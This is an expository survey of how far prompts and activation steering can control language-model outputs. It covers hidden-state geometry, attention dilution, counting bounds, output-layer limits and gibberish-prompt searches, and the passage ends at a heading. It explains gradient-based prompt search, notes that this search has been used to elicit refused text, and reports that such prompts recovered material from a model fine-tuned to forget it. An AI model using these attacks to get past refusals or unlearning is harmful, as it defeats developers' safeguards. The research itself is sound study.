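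*Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer* (2026) measures a vector's distance from a hull by finding the closest weighted average of the hull's points, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, and taking the remaining gap. The paper applies this to a modified attention layer in a small four-layer transformer, with 600 combinations of position and head per layer. The same calculation would work for a steered head, but comparing steering with prompting would require the hull of the whole vocabulary. The paper instead uses the value vectors of the text at hand, at most 64 of them in a 64-dimensional space. Their hull has at most 63 dimensions, so it has no volume in that space and almost any change to the output leaves it.

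A network with several heads can subtract, even though a single softmax head cannot. If a second head's output matrix reverses the sign of the casual token's value, attention to that token subtracts the value. More generally, according to *ZeroS* (2026), one softmax head reaches the convex hull of its values, while stacked heads reach the affine hull, in which weights still sum to one but may be negative. The weights in the steering vector sum to zero, so the outputs in the last row of the table lie in the affine hull, as would those at any other strength. A prompt may therefore be able to imitate the subtraction if training has produced other heads that do this. *Settling* (2026) also warns against extending the hull argument to complete transformers, since later nonlinear layers can turn an average into something that is not an average of valid alternatives.

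### A limit at every layer

A cruder bound does survive the later layers. In the standard design that Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, analyse, the model normalises each state before attention and again before the feedforward network. Normalisation caps the length of what each step receives. Attention then averages vectors of limited length and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix, so the length of its output has some maximum $A_\ell$ in layer $\ell$. The feedforward network is a continuous function on a bounded region, so its output has some maximum length $F_\ell$. If the longest token embedding has length *E*, every prompt produces a state with

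$$\lVert h^{(\ell)}\rVert \;\le\; B_\ell = E + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell}(A_j + F_j).$$

The length of the prompt doesn't appear in this bound, and neither does the wording. A million tokens cannot push a state past $B_\ell$.

Steering can. The steered state $h + \lambda v$ has a length of at least $\lambda\lVert v\rVert - B_\ell$, so its distance from every state that a prompt can produce is at least

$$\lambda\lVert v\rVert - 2B_\ell.$$

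If $B_\ell$ is 100 and the steering vector has length 10, any strength above 20 produces an unreachable state, and at strength 30 the nearest reachable state is at least 100 away. Unlike the argument from volume, this argument doesn't depend on exact arithmetic, because a gap of 100 is far larger than any rounding error. The argument also applies to soft prompts whose embeddings have a capped length.

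The bound $B_\ell$ assumes that every layer makes its largest possible contribution and that all these contributions point in the same direction. Real states will usually be much shorter than $B_\ell$. The bound therefore proves that extreme steering produces states no prompt can reach, but it doesn't settle whether a prompt can reach the states produced by moderate steering, which may be no longer than ordinary ones.

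### How long texts dilute a prompt

Softmax weights sum to one, so each added token leaves less weight for the others. If all the attention scores lie between −*S* and *S*, each token in a text of *n* tokens receives a weight of at most $e^{2S}/n$. As *n* grows, this limit goes to zero, and so does the influence of any single token through attention.

Yu and colleagues turn this into a bound on what a short instruction can do after a long document. Let *t* be the document, and let *x* and *z* be two instructions that have the same length and end in the same token. For any transformer of the kind they study, there is a constant *C* such that the final outputs differ by at most

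$$C \cdot \frac{\text{length of } x}{\text{length of } t}.$$

The two instructions must share a last token because the residual stream carries that token's embedding to the output without going through attention. Lengthening the document from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 makes the bound on a ten-token instruction's effect a hundred times smaller.

This limit can be weak because *C* can be very large. Suppose one instruction token has a score of 6 and the 100,000 tokens of the document all have a score of −6. Since $e^{12}$ is about 163,000, the instruction token still receives 62 per cent of the weight. With scores in this range, the cap on a single token's weight only drops below one when the text is longer than 163,000 tokens. A model that has learned to give instructions high scores can therefore follow them in very long contexts, although the bound still restricts their weight once the text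 is long enough.

Dilution takes effect at much shorter lengths when attention gives the important token about the same weight as the rest. Barbero and colleagues compare a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more, such as fifty 1s and fifty-one 1s. They prove that the two final states become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, which they call representational collapse. The extra token's key is nearly the same as that of the token before it, so it gets about the same attention weight. Suppose attention takes a plain average, the start token has value 1, and every other token has value 0. The output is then 1/51 for fifty 1s and 1/52 for fifty-one. These differ by less than 0.0004, and when they are added to a coordinate of about 1, bfloat16 rounding usually removes the difference.

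The proof assumes that the effect of position on attention fades with distance, and Barbero and colleagues show that the proof fails without an assumption of this kind. If the attention scores in one sequence alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and those in another alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, the two sets of attention weights stay a fixed distance apart, however long the sequences grow. Rotary embeddings do not guarantee that the assumption holds.

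However, collapse does occur in practice. Barbero and colleagues asked Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, to count the 1s in a sequence and measured how much its last-layer state changed when they added another 1. By about 50 digits, the difference was close to the limit of machine precision. The difference shrank more slowly when random digits came before the final 1 or 1s. Commas after every third digit kept the states apart in a copying task. The researchers also gave Google's Gemini 1.5 a row of 1s ending in a 0 and asked for the last digit. At about 300 digits, it began to answer "one", though a hint to check carefully helped considerably.

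These near-collisions are consistent with the injectivity proof, which rules out only exact equality. They are also consistent with the searches that found no collisions, because ordinary prompts rarely differ only by one more copy of a token that already fills the text. Near-collisions mean that a longer prompt does not always give more control over the model's state. Some sets of long prompts, however large, produce only states within a tiny region of the state space.

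The position of the prompt also matters. Barbero and colleagues bound how much the final state can change when the embedding of one input token changes, by summing over all the paths from that token to the last position. With two attention layers and five tokens, information from the first token can take five paths, since it can pass through any of the five positions between the layers. Information from the last token has only one path, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Early tokens, such as those of a system prompt, can therefore have more influence, but this isn't guaranteed, since each path counts in proportion to its attention weights. The calculation also treats those weights as constants, although they change with the prompt's wording.

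Steering avoids dilution at the point where it acts because it adds $\lambda v$ directly to a position. The addition is the same size after ten tokens as after 100,000.

### Counting outputs

Under greedy decoding, each prompt combined with a fixed text produces exactly one continuation. The number of reachable continuations therefore cannot exceed the number of possible prompts, which is finite if prompt length is limited.

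Falcon's vocabulary of $2^{16}$ tokens allows $2^{160}$ prompts of ten tokens and $2^{320}$ continuations of twenty tokens. The prompts therefore reach at most

$$\frac{2^{160}}{2^{320}} = 2^{-160}$$

of the continuations, or about one in $10^{48}$. Including shorter prompts changes this by less than a fiftieth of one per cent. The count uses nothing about the model, so better training or a different architecture would not improve it.

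Even when a model samples its tokens at random, a prompt can give a probability of at least 1 per cent to at most 100 continuations, because the probabilities of all continuations sum to one. Ten-token prompts can therefore give at least a 1 per cent chance to a share of less than $2^{-153}$ of all twenty-token continuations.

Yu and colleagues apply the same comparison to prompts whose length grows with the answer. With a vocabulary of size *T*, there are $T^L$ answers of length *L* and at most $(T+1)^{cL^d}$ prompts of up to $cL^d$ tokens. If *d* is less than 1, the prompt grows more slowly than the answer, and the share of answers that prompts can reach goes to zero as *L* grows. For example, if the prompt can be ten times the square root of the answer's length, a 100-token answer allows a prompt of up to 100 tokens, and the comparison rules out almost no answers. A 10,000-token answer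 allows a prompt of only 1,000 tokens, and almost every answer of that length is out of reach.

But nearly all of the excluded continuations are gibberish. If natural text carries about 3 bits of information per token once the context is known, a given text has roughly $2^{60}$ typical twenty-token continuations, far fewer than the $2^{160}$ ten-token prompts. Counting therefore cannot rule out that ten-token prompts, or even four-token ones, reach all of these continuations, so the strong limit it places on reaching arbitrary strings becomes very weak for sensible text.

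Counting also limits steering, but only for much longer continuations. At 16 bits per coordinate, a steering vector with 2,048 coordinates carries as much information as 2,048 tokens from Falcon's vocabulary, so counting alone can show that some continuations are unreachable only when they are longer than 2,048 tokens. This argument counts the vectors an operator can choose from, many of which may well lead to the same text.

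### Limits of the output layer

The model's final state always passes through the output layer, which gives each token a score called a logit. This layer's limits apply equally to steering and prompting.

The logits are $z = Wh + b$, where *h* is the final state after normalisation and each row of *W* is the output vector of one token. If *h* has 2,048 coordinates and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, the possible logit vectors span at most 2,048 of the 128,000 dimensions. Setting the logits of 2,048 suitably chosen tokens therefore determines all the others. For almost any full set of token probabilities an operator might want, no final state produces it, even among the states that no prompt can reach.

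The final normalisation further restricts the outputs a model can produce. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, point out that normalisation puts states on a sphere, which the linear map then stretches and rotates into an ellipsoid. A small constant that prevents division by zero pulls the points slightly inside the surface, though less so in larger models. Finlayson and colleagues use the ellipsoid to identify which model produced an output. In their tests on four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B, the model that had produced an output always matched it best, by several orders of magnitude. Steering anywhere before the final normalisation leaves the output on the same ellipsoid, so this test could not tell a steered output from a prompted one.

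The sphere also limits what a very strong steering vector can do. If the operator adds $\lambda v$ to the last state just before normalisation, only the direction of $h + \lambda v$ matters. Suppose $h$ has a length of 100 and $v$ has a length of 1 and is perpendicular to it. At a strength of 100, the sum lies 45 degrees from $v$; at 1,000, it lies less than 6 degrees away. Increasing the strength can move the state before normalisation arbitrarily far from the reachable set, but the next-token probabilities approach a fixed limit. That limit is the same for every text, so the output depends less and less on the prompt.

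Some tokens may be impossible to rank first from any state at all. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, prove this for tokens whose output vectors lie inside the convex hull of the others, in a layer without the constant *b*. If token *p* has the output vector $w_p = \sum_i c_i w_i$, with weights that are positive and sum to one, then

$$w_p \cdot h = \sum_i c_i\,(w_i \cdot h) \;\le\; \max_i\, (w_i \cdot h).$$

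If a token's output vector is a weighted average of other tokens' output vectors, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, so at least one of them is as high or higher. Suppose three tokens have the output vectors (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and "Dear" has (0, 0). The logit for "Dear" is then always 0. Half the first token's logit plus a quarter of each of the other two also equals 0, so at least one of the three logits must be 0 or higher. Under greedy decoding, no prompt or steering vector could therefore make the model reliably open a note with "Dear". Random sampling could still produce it, but with a probability of at most one half.

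Demeter and colleagues looked for such words in small models that predate the current generation of transformers, with output vectors of 50 to 200 dimensions. In one architecture, the 500 interior words that reached the highest probabilities in the training text had peak probabilities averaging 0.004 per cent at 50 dimensions and 0.113 per cent at 200, compared with 44 and 99 per cent for words classified as lying on the hull. They used an approximate classification, tuned to label at least 1,000 words as interior, so it doesn't give a reliable count of the words affected.

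*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) replaced the approximation with an exact test that also accounts for the constant *b*. A token can rank first only if some *h* gives it a higher logit than every other token. Each comparison confines *h* to one side of a plane, so a linear program can determine whether any *h* satisfies them all. The test limited each coordinate of *h* to between −100 and 100.

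Grivas and colleagues found no impossible tokens in seven widely used language models, including GPT-2 and BERT. Thirteen of 143 translation models had some, but nearly all of these were fragments or noise that a translator would not need. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied their code to two more language models and again found none. All these models are old, but the result should carry over to newer ones because a point in a space with many dimensions is rarely surrounded by the others. When Grivas and colleagues drew 10,000 output vectors at random, they expected no impossible tokens above about 30 dimensions, and current models have thousands of dimensions.

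The complete ranking of tokens is much more restricted than which token can rank first. With four tokens and two dimensions, only 12 of the 24 possible orders can occur. Training can change which 12 they are, but not how many. This limit affects an operator who cares about the order of all the alternatives to "Dear", but almost certainly not one who only wants "Dear" to come first.

The test by Grivas and colleagues shows only whether a suitable *h* exists. Someone who can write to the input of the output layer can supply that vector directly, but a prompt has to lead the model to a state in the same region. Grivas and colleagues caution that the earlier layers may be unable to reach some regions that the output layer allows.

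## The case that some prompt can produce almost any output

Researchers can test whether some prompt produces a given output by having a computer search for one. The prompts it finds usually look like gibberish, but they work often enough to support the view that prompts can control a model very strongly. On this view, people get limited control from prompts because they write in ordinary language, while more effective token strings exist that nobody would think to type.

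### How the search works

Suppose the model is about to open the meeting note with "Hi", and we want a short prefix that makes it write "Dear" instead. A computer can try every prefix of one token. For Falcon-7b, one of the models Bhargava and colleagues tested, all 65,536 runs together take one to four minutes on a single processor. Trying every prefix of two tokens would take 65,536 times as long, or at least 45 days for one target.

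For longer prompts, the search uses gradients to decide what to try. Let *L* be the log-probability of the target and *e* the embedding of the token at one position in the prompt. Replacing this token with one whose embedding is *e′* changes *L* by approximately

$$(e' - e)\cdot \nabla_e L.$$

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient at every position, so the computer can estimate the effect of every possible token swap without running the model on each one. The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and a swap is a large change. The search therefore runs the model on a sample of the promising swaps, keeps the one that most raises the target's probability, and repeats from the new prompt. Researchers have also used the best-known version, greedy coordinate gradient, to elicit text that developers trained their models to refuse. Computing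 the gradient requires the model's weights, so these experiments use open models.

### Reaching a single token

Bhargava and colleagues took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles, chose a target for the next token, and searched for a prefix that would make the model produce it under greedy decoding. They started with one-token prefixes and tried longer ones until one worked or they reached ten tokens. To summarise the results, they call a model k-epsilon controllable on a set of passages and targets if some prefix of at most *k* tokens produces the target in at least a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of cases.

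| Target | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that came next in the article | 97.16% | 98.64% | 97.00% |
| One of the model's own 75 most likely next tokens | 89.39% | 85.49% | 85.71% |
| A token drawn uniformly from the model's ranking | 46.43% | not tested | not tested |

In the first row, Falcon-7b is k-epsilon controllable on the 5,000 pairs tested, with *k* = 10 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.0284. This is the easiest of the three tests because the model was trained to predict the next token, and it will often have ranked the right token at or near the top without any prompt. The second row is more informative, but its 1,875 pairs for Falcon-7b come from only 25 passages, so one difficult passage could account for up to 75 failures.

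The third test had 616 pairs, and most of its targets were absurd continuations of the passage. The search found prompts that produced 286 of the targets. Among these, a token's original rank hardly affected how long the prompt had to be, and some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer. A very low probability in one context is therefore poor evidence that no prompt can produce the token.

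In the first test, each additional prompt token reduced the share of failures by a roughly constant factor. If this continued, somewhat longer prompts would reach nearly every such target, but Bhargava and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds beyond ten tokens.

All these figures are lower bounds, because a failed search does not prove that no working prompt exists. At each prompt length of four tokens or more, the search tested about 26,000 prompts, a negligible share of those possible. The true share of reachable targets in the third row could therefore be anywhere from 46.43 to 100 per cent.

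Even the one-token search, which tries the whole vocabulary, can miss a solution. Suppose one prefix gives "Dear" a probability of 30 per cent and "Hi" 40 per cent, while another gives "Dear" 20 per cent and no other token more than 10. Only the second makes the model write "Dear" under greedy decoding. But the search keeps the first, because it selects the prefix that gives the target the highest probability, even if another token is more likely.

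A single token is also a very small part of what people want from a model. After "Dear", the model generates the next token with the gibberish still in its context, and the rest of the note may be as casual as before. To produce a particular 20-token sentence, one prompt has to make each token rank first in turn.

### From one token to whole sentences

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for 20-token prompts that would make Llama 2 and Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama, write specific texts word for word. The texts were news headlines and the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles and corporate emails. Success rates were much lower than for single tokens. The search succeeded for 66 per cent of the Wikipedia sentences, 40 per cent of the headlines and 35 per cent of the email sentences on the smaller Vicuna model. On the larger Llama model, the rates were 30, 13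 and 13 per cent respectively.

The search failed more often on longer targets. Across all the data, it succeeded for 91 per cent of targets of up to ten tokens on the smaller Vicuna model and 71 per cent on the smaller Llama model. For targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20 per cent and 10 per cent respectively. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the gibberish mainly affects the first few tokens, after which the model relies increasingly on what it has already written. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised the smaller Llama model's success rate on Wikipedia sentences from 40 to 67 per cent.

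When the targets were strings of random tokens, the search succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. The counting bound explains this for strings longer than the prompt. It doesn't rule out short prompts for shorter strings, so the search may have missed prompts that exist for those. Either way, the evidence that some prompt can produce almost any output is mainly for outputs that resemble natural text.

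Finding a prompt for such text often requires no search. Cherepanova and Zou compared their gibberish with the instruction "Repeat this sentence", followed by the target. On the smaller Vicuna model, the instruction gave the tokens of the Wikipedia sentences a typical probability of 91 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for successful gibberish. On the smaller Llama model, the instruction gave only 15 per cent and the gibberish 55. A chat model may open with a pleasantry before it repeats anything, which would lower the instruction's figure. If a model copies reliably, some prompt can produce almost any sentence that fits in its context, but that prompt has to contain the sentence. The searches led to the less obvious finding that a prompt can produce many sentences without containing them.

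They also tried a Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. The search could still make it reproduce 36 per cent of 60 sentences about the books, compared with 66 per cent for the original model.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, extend the search to 17 open models from several families, with and without instruction training. Their target is the behaviour of an existing natural prompt *p\** rather than a fixed text. They sample continuations $d_1, \dots, d_n$ from the model after *p\** and look for a gibberish prompt *p* that makes the same continuations about as probable, by minimising

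$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p)\Big].$$

With enough samples, this approaches the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. Two different prompts almost surely never give identical probabilities, so the search can only approach zero. Melamed and colleagues report that the prompts the search found produce outputs functionally similar to those of the natural prompts. This is closer to controlling a whole output distribution than the single-token tests were. But every target distribution in the experiment came from a prompt, so the result shows that several prompts can have nearly the same effect, not that prompts can produce distributions chosen in some other way.

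### Why gibberish prompts work

Many of these prompts contain recognisable clues. For example, a prompt that made Llama write that Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis included "henn", "Road", "Minnesota" and "wiki". Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although neither word appeared in any target, and prompts for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". The model's training data probably includes many texts in which such words accompany encyclopedia entries or headlines. Cherepanova and Zou found that a 20-token prompt contained about two of the target's tokens on average, but prompts with more target tokens were no more successful.

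A model's output often depends mostly on a few tokens in the prompt. Melamed and colleagues removed one token at a time and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. In a small model trained on children's stories, removing the full stop from "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." had the largest effect, with a score of 14.8, followed by removing "Tom" at 7.7. For the sentence's gibberish counterpart, removing the final full stop also had the largest effect, at 16.2, and the next-highest score was 2.8. The last token's influence is partly explained by its direct route to the output through the residual stream. Natural prompts generally depend on a few tokens too, so this pattern alone does not distinguish gibberish from natural text.

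Gibberish prompts use rarer tokens. Melamed and colleagues suggest that training may have left the embeddings of rare tokens less developed, which would give these tokens stronger gradients and make the search more likely to select them.

The prompts are also fragile. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70 per cent of the successful prompts that Cherepanova and Zou tested, and removing the punctuation from those for Llama 2 broke 97 per cent. So a search can find a prompt that produces one exact string without finding a general way to control the model.

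On some tasks, however, optimised prompts generalise better than human ones. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, tested two small open models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, on completing facts such as which continent a place belongs to. For that relation, a search found a five-token template containing "Antarctica", an equals sign and "Station" that outperformed "belongs to the continent of". On facts not used in the search, machine-made templates of real tokens were right 43 per cent of the time on the smaller model and 46 per cent on the larger, compared with 30 and 29 per cent for human templates. The gap also reflects extra tuning, because the search had up to 1,000 training facts for each relation and the human templates were not comparably tuned.

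### Similar outputs from different states

Kervadec and colleagues also compared the feedforward units activated by three types of prompt: human-written templates, machine-made templates of real tokens, and trained vectors. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 between prompts of different types. A linear classifier could distinguish any two types using the activations at any layer.

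The overlap also predicted how often two prompts gave the same answer, but only when both were of the same type. In OPT-350m, the correlation between activation overlap and agreement was 0.66 for pairs of human templates, but 0.01 when a human template was paired with a machine-made one. In the larger model, the figures were 0.60 and 0.13. Two prompts can therefore agree on the answer while activating largely different parts of the network.

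Later work on other models also found differences. Cherepanova and Zou plotted the last-layer state at the end of each prompt in two dimensions, and natural, random and optimized prompts formed separate clusters. This kind of plot is designed to keep close neighbours together, but the distances between clusters can be misleading. Melamed and colleagues trained classifiers on only a few coordinates of the last token's state that distinguished optimized from natural prompts with high accuracy.

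None of this shows that the states are far from natural ones. A linear classifier can separate two groups of points that lie close together, as long as they fall on opposite sides of a plane. The classifiers of Melamed and colleagues also did little better than chance at telling natural prompts from randomly generated ones. If the classifiers measured how unnatural a state is, they should have detected random prompts easily, especially since those prompts formed their own cluster in the plots of Cherepanova and Zou.

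A further experiment casts doubt on the idea that gibberish relies on a separate mechanism. Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive coordinates of the hidden states to zero and measured how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. They expected a larger change for optimized prompts than for natural ones, but in most layers the change was about the same. Gibberish prompts are thus recognisable from the hidden states, but the model may process them in much the same way as natural text.

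Steering is therefore not the only way to create states that differ from those of natural text. None of these comparisons includes steered states. Including them would require searching for prompts that activate a chosen internal direction.

### Controllability over meaningful sentences

Experiments can only test one target at a time, so some researchers have looked for general theorems. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) considers only meaningful sentences, defined as those that can be assembled from segments of text found on the internet. It calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes the model produce that sentence almost surely, and it concludes that well-trained models are controllable in this sense.

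The conclusion depends on a postulate that is close to the conclusion. Soatto and colleagues assume that the map from meaningful inputs to meaningful outputs is surjective, which means that every meaningful output has at least one meaningful input that leads to it. They present this as a hypothesis and note that there are too many possible inputs to test it exhaustively.

Their definition of a well-trained model does not supply the missing proof. It requires every sentence the model can produce with at least some fixed probability to be meaningful, which limits how much gibberish the model can write but does not guarantee that it can write every meaningful sentence. A model that answered every prompt with "The meeting is on Thursday" would satisfy the definition but be almost impossible to control.

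Soatto and colleagues prove a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for controlling the last few tokens of a conversation in which the user and the model take turns. The necessary condition is that, with the most recent tokens held fixed, changing the older ones can produce any next token. The sufficient condition is that there is a single earlier position where, whatever the rest of the text is, each token placed there leads to a different next token, so every token in the vocabulary comes up exactly once.

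If we read this as a statement about tokens under greedy decoding, real models do not meet the sufficient condition for controllability. Replacing "a" with "the" early in a long note usually leaves the next token unchanged, and one such case violates the condition. The models could still be controllable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The theory is also of little use for optimized strings. Soatto and colleagues point out that gibberish takes a model outside the distribution it learned from, where their analysis cannot predict what it will reach. Bhargava and colleagues deliberately allow meaningless prompts, for practical reasons. The best experimental evidence for strong control therefore comes from prompts the theory doesn't cover.

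### A transformer that can run any program

A different kind of proof treats the prompt as a computer program. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that one fixed transformer can calculate every computable function, given the right prompt for each. A function is computable if it can be calculated by some Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The function's input comes after the prompt and can be any length, and the same prompt works for every input.

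They build the proof around a machine with two tapes of zeros and ones and a very small set of instructions. An instruction can move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction if the current digit is 0 or if it is 1, or halt. For example, five instructions are enough to flip a digit:

1. If the digit is 1, go to instruction 4.
2. Write 1.
3. Halt.
4. Write 0.
5. Halt.

The prompt encodes such a list of instructions in the transformer's alphabet. Qiu and colleagues choose the weights so that the transformer looks up the current instruction, carries it out and records the step as new tokens. The transformer uses attention to these records to compute what is on the tapes at any moment. When the program halts, a simple procedure extracts the answer from the generated text. A function that takes *t* steps on a Turing machine requires at most on the order of $t \log t$ generated tokens.

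This covers any fixed output, because a program can print it. The prompt for a million 1s can be short, since the program only needs a loop. For a random string, the program has to contain nearly all the information in the string, so the prompt grows with the length of the output, as the counting bound requires.

The proof applies to a transformer with weights built for this purpose, not to models that learned their weights from text. It also assumes exact arithmetic and attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions instead of spreading it with softmax. The model must be able to generate as many intermediate tokens as the program requires, and no fixed context window is long enough for every program. Qiu and colleagues note that the result fails without intermediate tokens, because transformers that must answer immediately cannot compute every function. Bhargava and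 colleagues counted only immediate answers and left the effect of intermediate reasoning for later work, so their experiments may understate what prompts can do when a model reasons before answering.

The constructed transformer also shows how different reaching any hidden state is from producing any output. Prompts can make it compute anything a computer can, even though they can reach almost none of the vectors its hidden states could take.

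### Strengthening a behaviour the model already has

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, aim at behaviour instead of exact text. Their theorem concerns undesirable behaviours, but the argument works equally well for formality. Suppose that the model's distribution over texts is a mixture of two components,

$$P = \alpha P_{\text{formal}} + (1-\alpha)P_{\text{rest}},$$

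where the share $\alpha$ may be tiny. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt *s* the weight of the formal component becomes

$$\frac{\alpha P_{\text{formal}}(s)}{\alpha P_{\text{formal}}(s) + (1-\alpha)P_{\text{rest}}(s)}.$$

If *s* consists of formal sentences, each one is more probable under the formal component and shifts weight towards it. Let $\beta$ be a lower bound on the average gain per sentence, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The theorem says that some prompt brings the model's average behaviour score to within $\varepsilon$ of the level guaranteed for the component, with a length in sentences of

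$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right).$$

Because $\alpha$ appears inside a logarithm, rarer behaviours need only slightly longer prompts. With $\beta = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a component with a share of one in a million needs a prompt of four sentences, and one with a share of one in a trillion needs seven. Under some further assumptions, an opposing instruction already in the context, such as an operator's request for casual notes, increases the required length roughly in proportion to the instruction's length.

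The theorem applies only if the formal component remains formal after every possible prompt. People often omit this condition and summarise the theorem as saying that a prompt can bring out any behaviour with a non-zero probability. Suppose each sentence a model writes has a 1 per cent chance of being formal, whatever came before. No prompt can raise that chance, and the theorem does not apply because the model has no component that stays formal. Real models respond to context far more than this one does, so the assumption is more plausible for them, but it still needs evidence for each behaviour.

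Wolf and colleagues looked for such evidence in Llama 2. They could not extract the components of the mixture, so they used a fine-tuned copy of the 13-billion-parameter chat model as a stand-in for one of them. For agreeableness, their estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ predicted that behaviour would change after about three sentences from the disagreeable copy, which was close to what they observed. This supports the predicted dynamics, but a fine-tuned copy may not resemble any component of the original model.

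These prompts are ordinary sentences that display the desired behaviour, unlike the optimized strings. But the theorem shows only that they can move the model towards one end of a scale, not that a prompt can hold a note's formality at a chosen value such as 0.6.

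## The case that ordinary prompts give only partial control

Someone who wants a meeting note with a formality of 0.6 will probably type "Write this 60 per cent formally". If that fails, it doesn't help them that some string of gibberish might have worked. Several groups therefore judge control by what ordinary instructions achieve. They find that instructions often move an attribute in the right direction but are poor at setting it to a chosen value.

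Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate what a model can produce from what a user can get it to produce. They sample an output from a model and ask people to reproduce it by prompting, so every target is something the model can produce. All the image and language models in a large user study still did poorly. The test measures users as well as models, since people may not know what to type. An automated test can remove the users by drawing prompts at random from a fixed template.

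### Estimating control from a sample of prompts

Cheng and colleagues built GenCtrl, an Apple toolkit, to do this. In the formality task, the opening requests differ only in the requested percentage, which the program draws uniformly between 0 and 100. The feedback messages also follow a fixed template. Each conversation starts from a different opening line, which another model wrote without any reference to formality.

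Cheng and colleagues divide the range of scores into *N* bins. Their tolerance $\gamma$ of 0.1 gives ten bins, each 0.1 wide. A bin counts as reachable from a starting context if at least a share *p* of the sampled prompts lead to it. Setting *p* to 0.05 excludes any bin that fewer than one in twenty prompts lead to. The $\alpha$-controllable set contains the bins reachable from at least a share $1-\alpha$ of starting contexts. For example, if sentences of 2, 3, 5 and 8 words are each reachable from three of four openings, and no other length is, these four lengths form the controllable set for $\alpha = 0.25$.

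Two theorems say how many samples the estimate needs. The first concerns a single starting context. If the number of sampled prompts *m* satisfies

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\; \frac{\log(\delta_R/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta_R$ the samples hit every bin that counts as reachable. All *m* samples miss a given reachable bin with probability at most $(1-p)^m$, so they miss at least one of *N* bins with probability at most $N(1-p)^m$. Requiring this to be no more than $\delta_R$ gives the formula. The argument uses nothing about the model.

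The second theorem concerns the number of starting contexts, *k*. The algorithm estimates a reachable set for each context and keeps only the bins that appear in all of them. If

$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)},$$

then the bins that the algorithm keeps by mistake have a total weight below $\epsilon$, with confidence at least

$$(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k.$$

A bin's weight is the share of contexts from which it is reachable. According to the proof, a bin with weight below $1-\alpha$ survives *k* draws with probability below $(1-\alpha)^k$.

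Take ten bins, with *p* = 0.05, $\alpha$ = 0.1, $\epsilon$ = 0.05 and $\delta_C$ = 0.05. The second formula gives log(0.0025)/log(0.9), or 56.9, so the test needs 57 starting contexts. The number of prompts per context then depends on $\delta_R$:

| $\delta_R$ | Prompts per context | Total runs | Guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 104 | 5,928 | About 5% |
| 0.001 | 180 | 10,260 | About 90% |

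The guarantee requires all 57 reachable sets to be complete, so a 5 per cent risk per context leaves a confidence of only about 0.05 ($0.95^{57}$). Reducing the risk fifty-fold takes just 76 more prompts per context, because *m* grows with the logarithm of $1/\delta_R$. Cheng and colleagues' software chooses $\delta_R$ and $\delta_C$ to minimise the number of runs. For the 95 per cent confidence they use in their experiments, the same formulas require about 12,400 runs.

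These are worst-case figures. When Cheng and colleagues tested the first theorem on Gemma3-4B, they reached the same confidence with about 40 prompts instead of the 104 the formula requires.

### Errors in the estimate

The algorithm can leave out bins that belong in the controllable set. Cheng and colleagues write that it has no such false negatives, but it drops a bin as soon as one context fails to reach it. A bin reachable from 95 per cent of contexts qualifies under $\alpha$ = 0.1, yet it remains after 57 draws only about 5 per cent of the time. A finding that a model is not fully controllable could therefore come from a single failed context, though a finding of full controllability is strong.

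The second theorem also has a gap in the other direction. Its proof treats every sampled reachable set as exact, but the first theorem guarantees only that the set includes all the common bins. The set may also include rarer ones. Suppose that 85 per cent of contexts reach a bin with half of their prompts and the rest reach it with 4 per cent of theirs. The bin doesn't qualify, because 4 per cent is below *p*. But even in those contexts, at least one of 180 prompts will almost always reach it, so the algorithm will almost always keep it.

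This error matters little to someone who only wants to know whether some prompt reaches the bin, since one of the sampled prompts did. The argument holds again if we count a bin as reachable whenever any prompt from the template reaches it. A bin that fewer than 90 per cent of contexts can reach then has a probability below 0.0025 of being reached in all 57 sampled contexts, so the chance of any false positive among ten bins is at most 2.5 per cent.

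### Formality in small models

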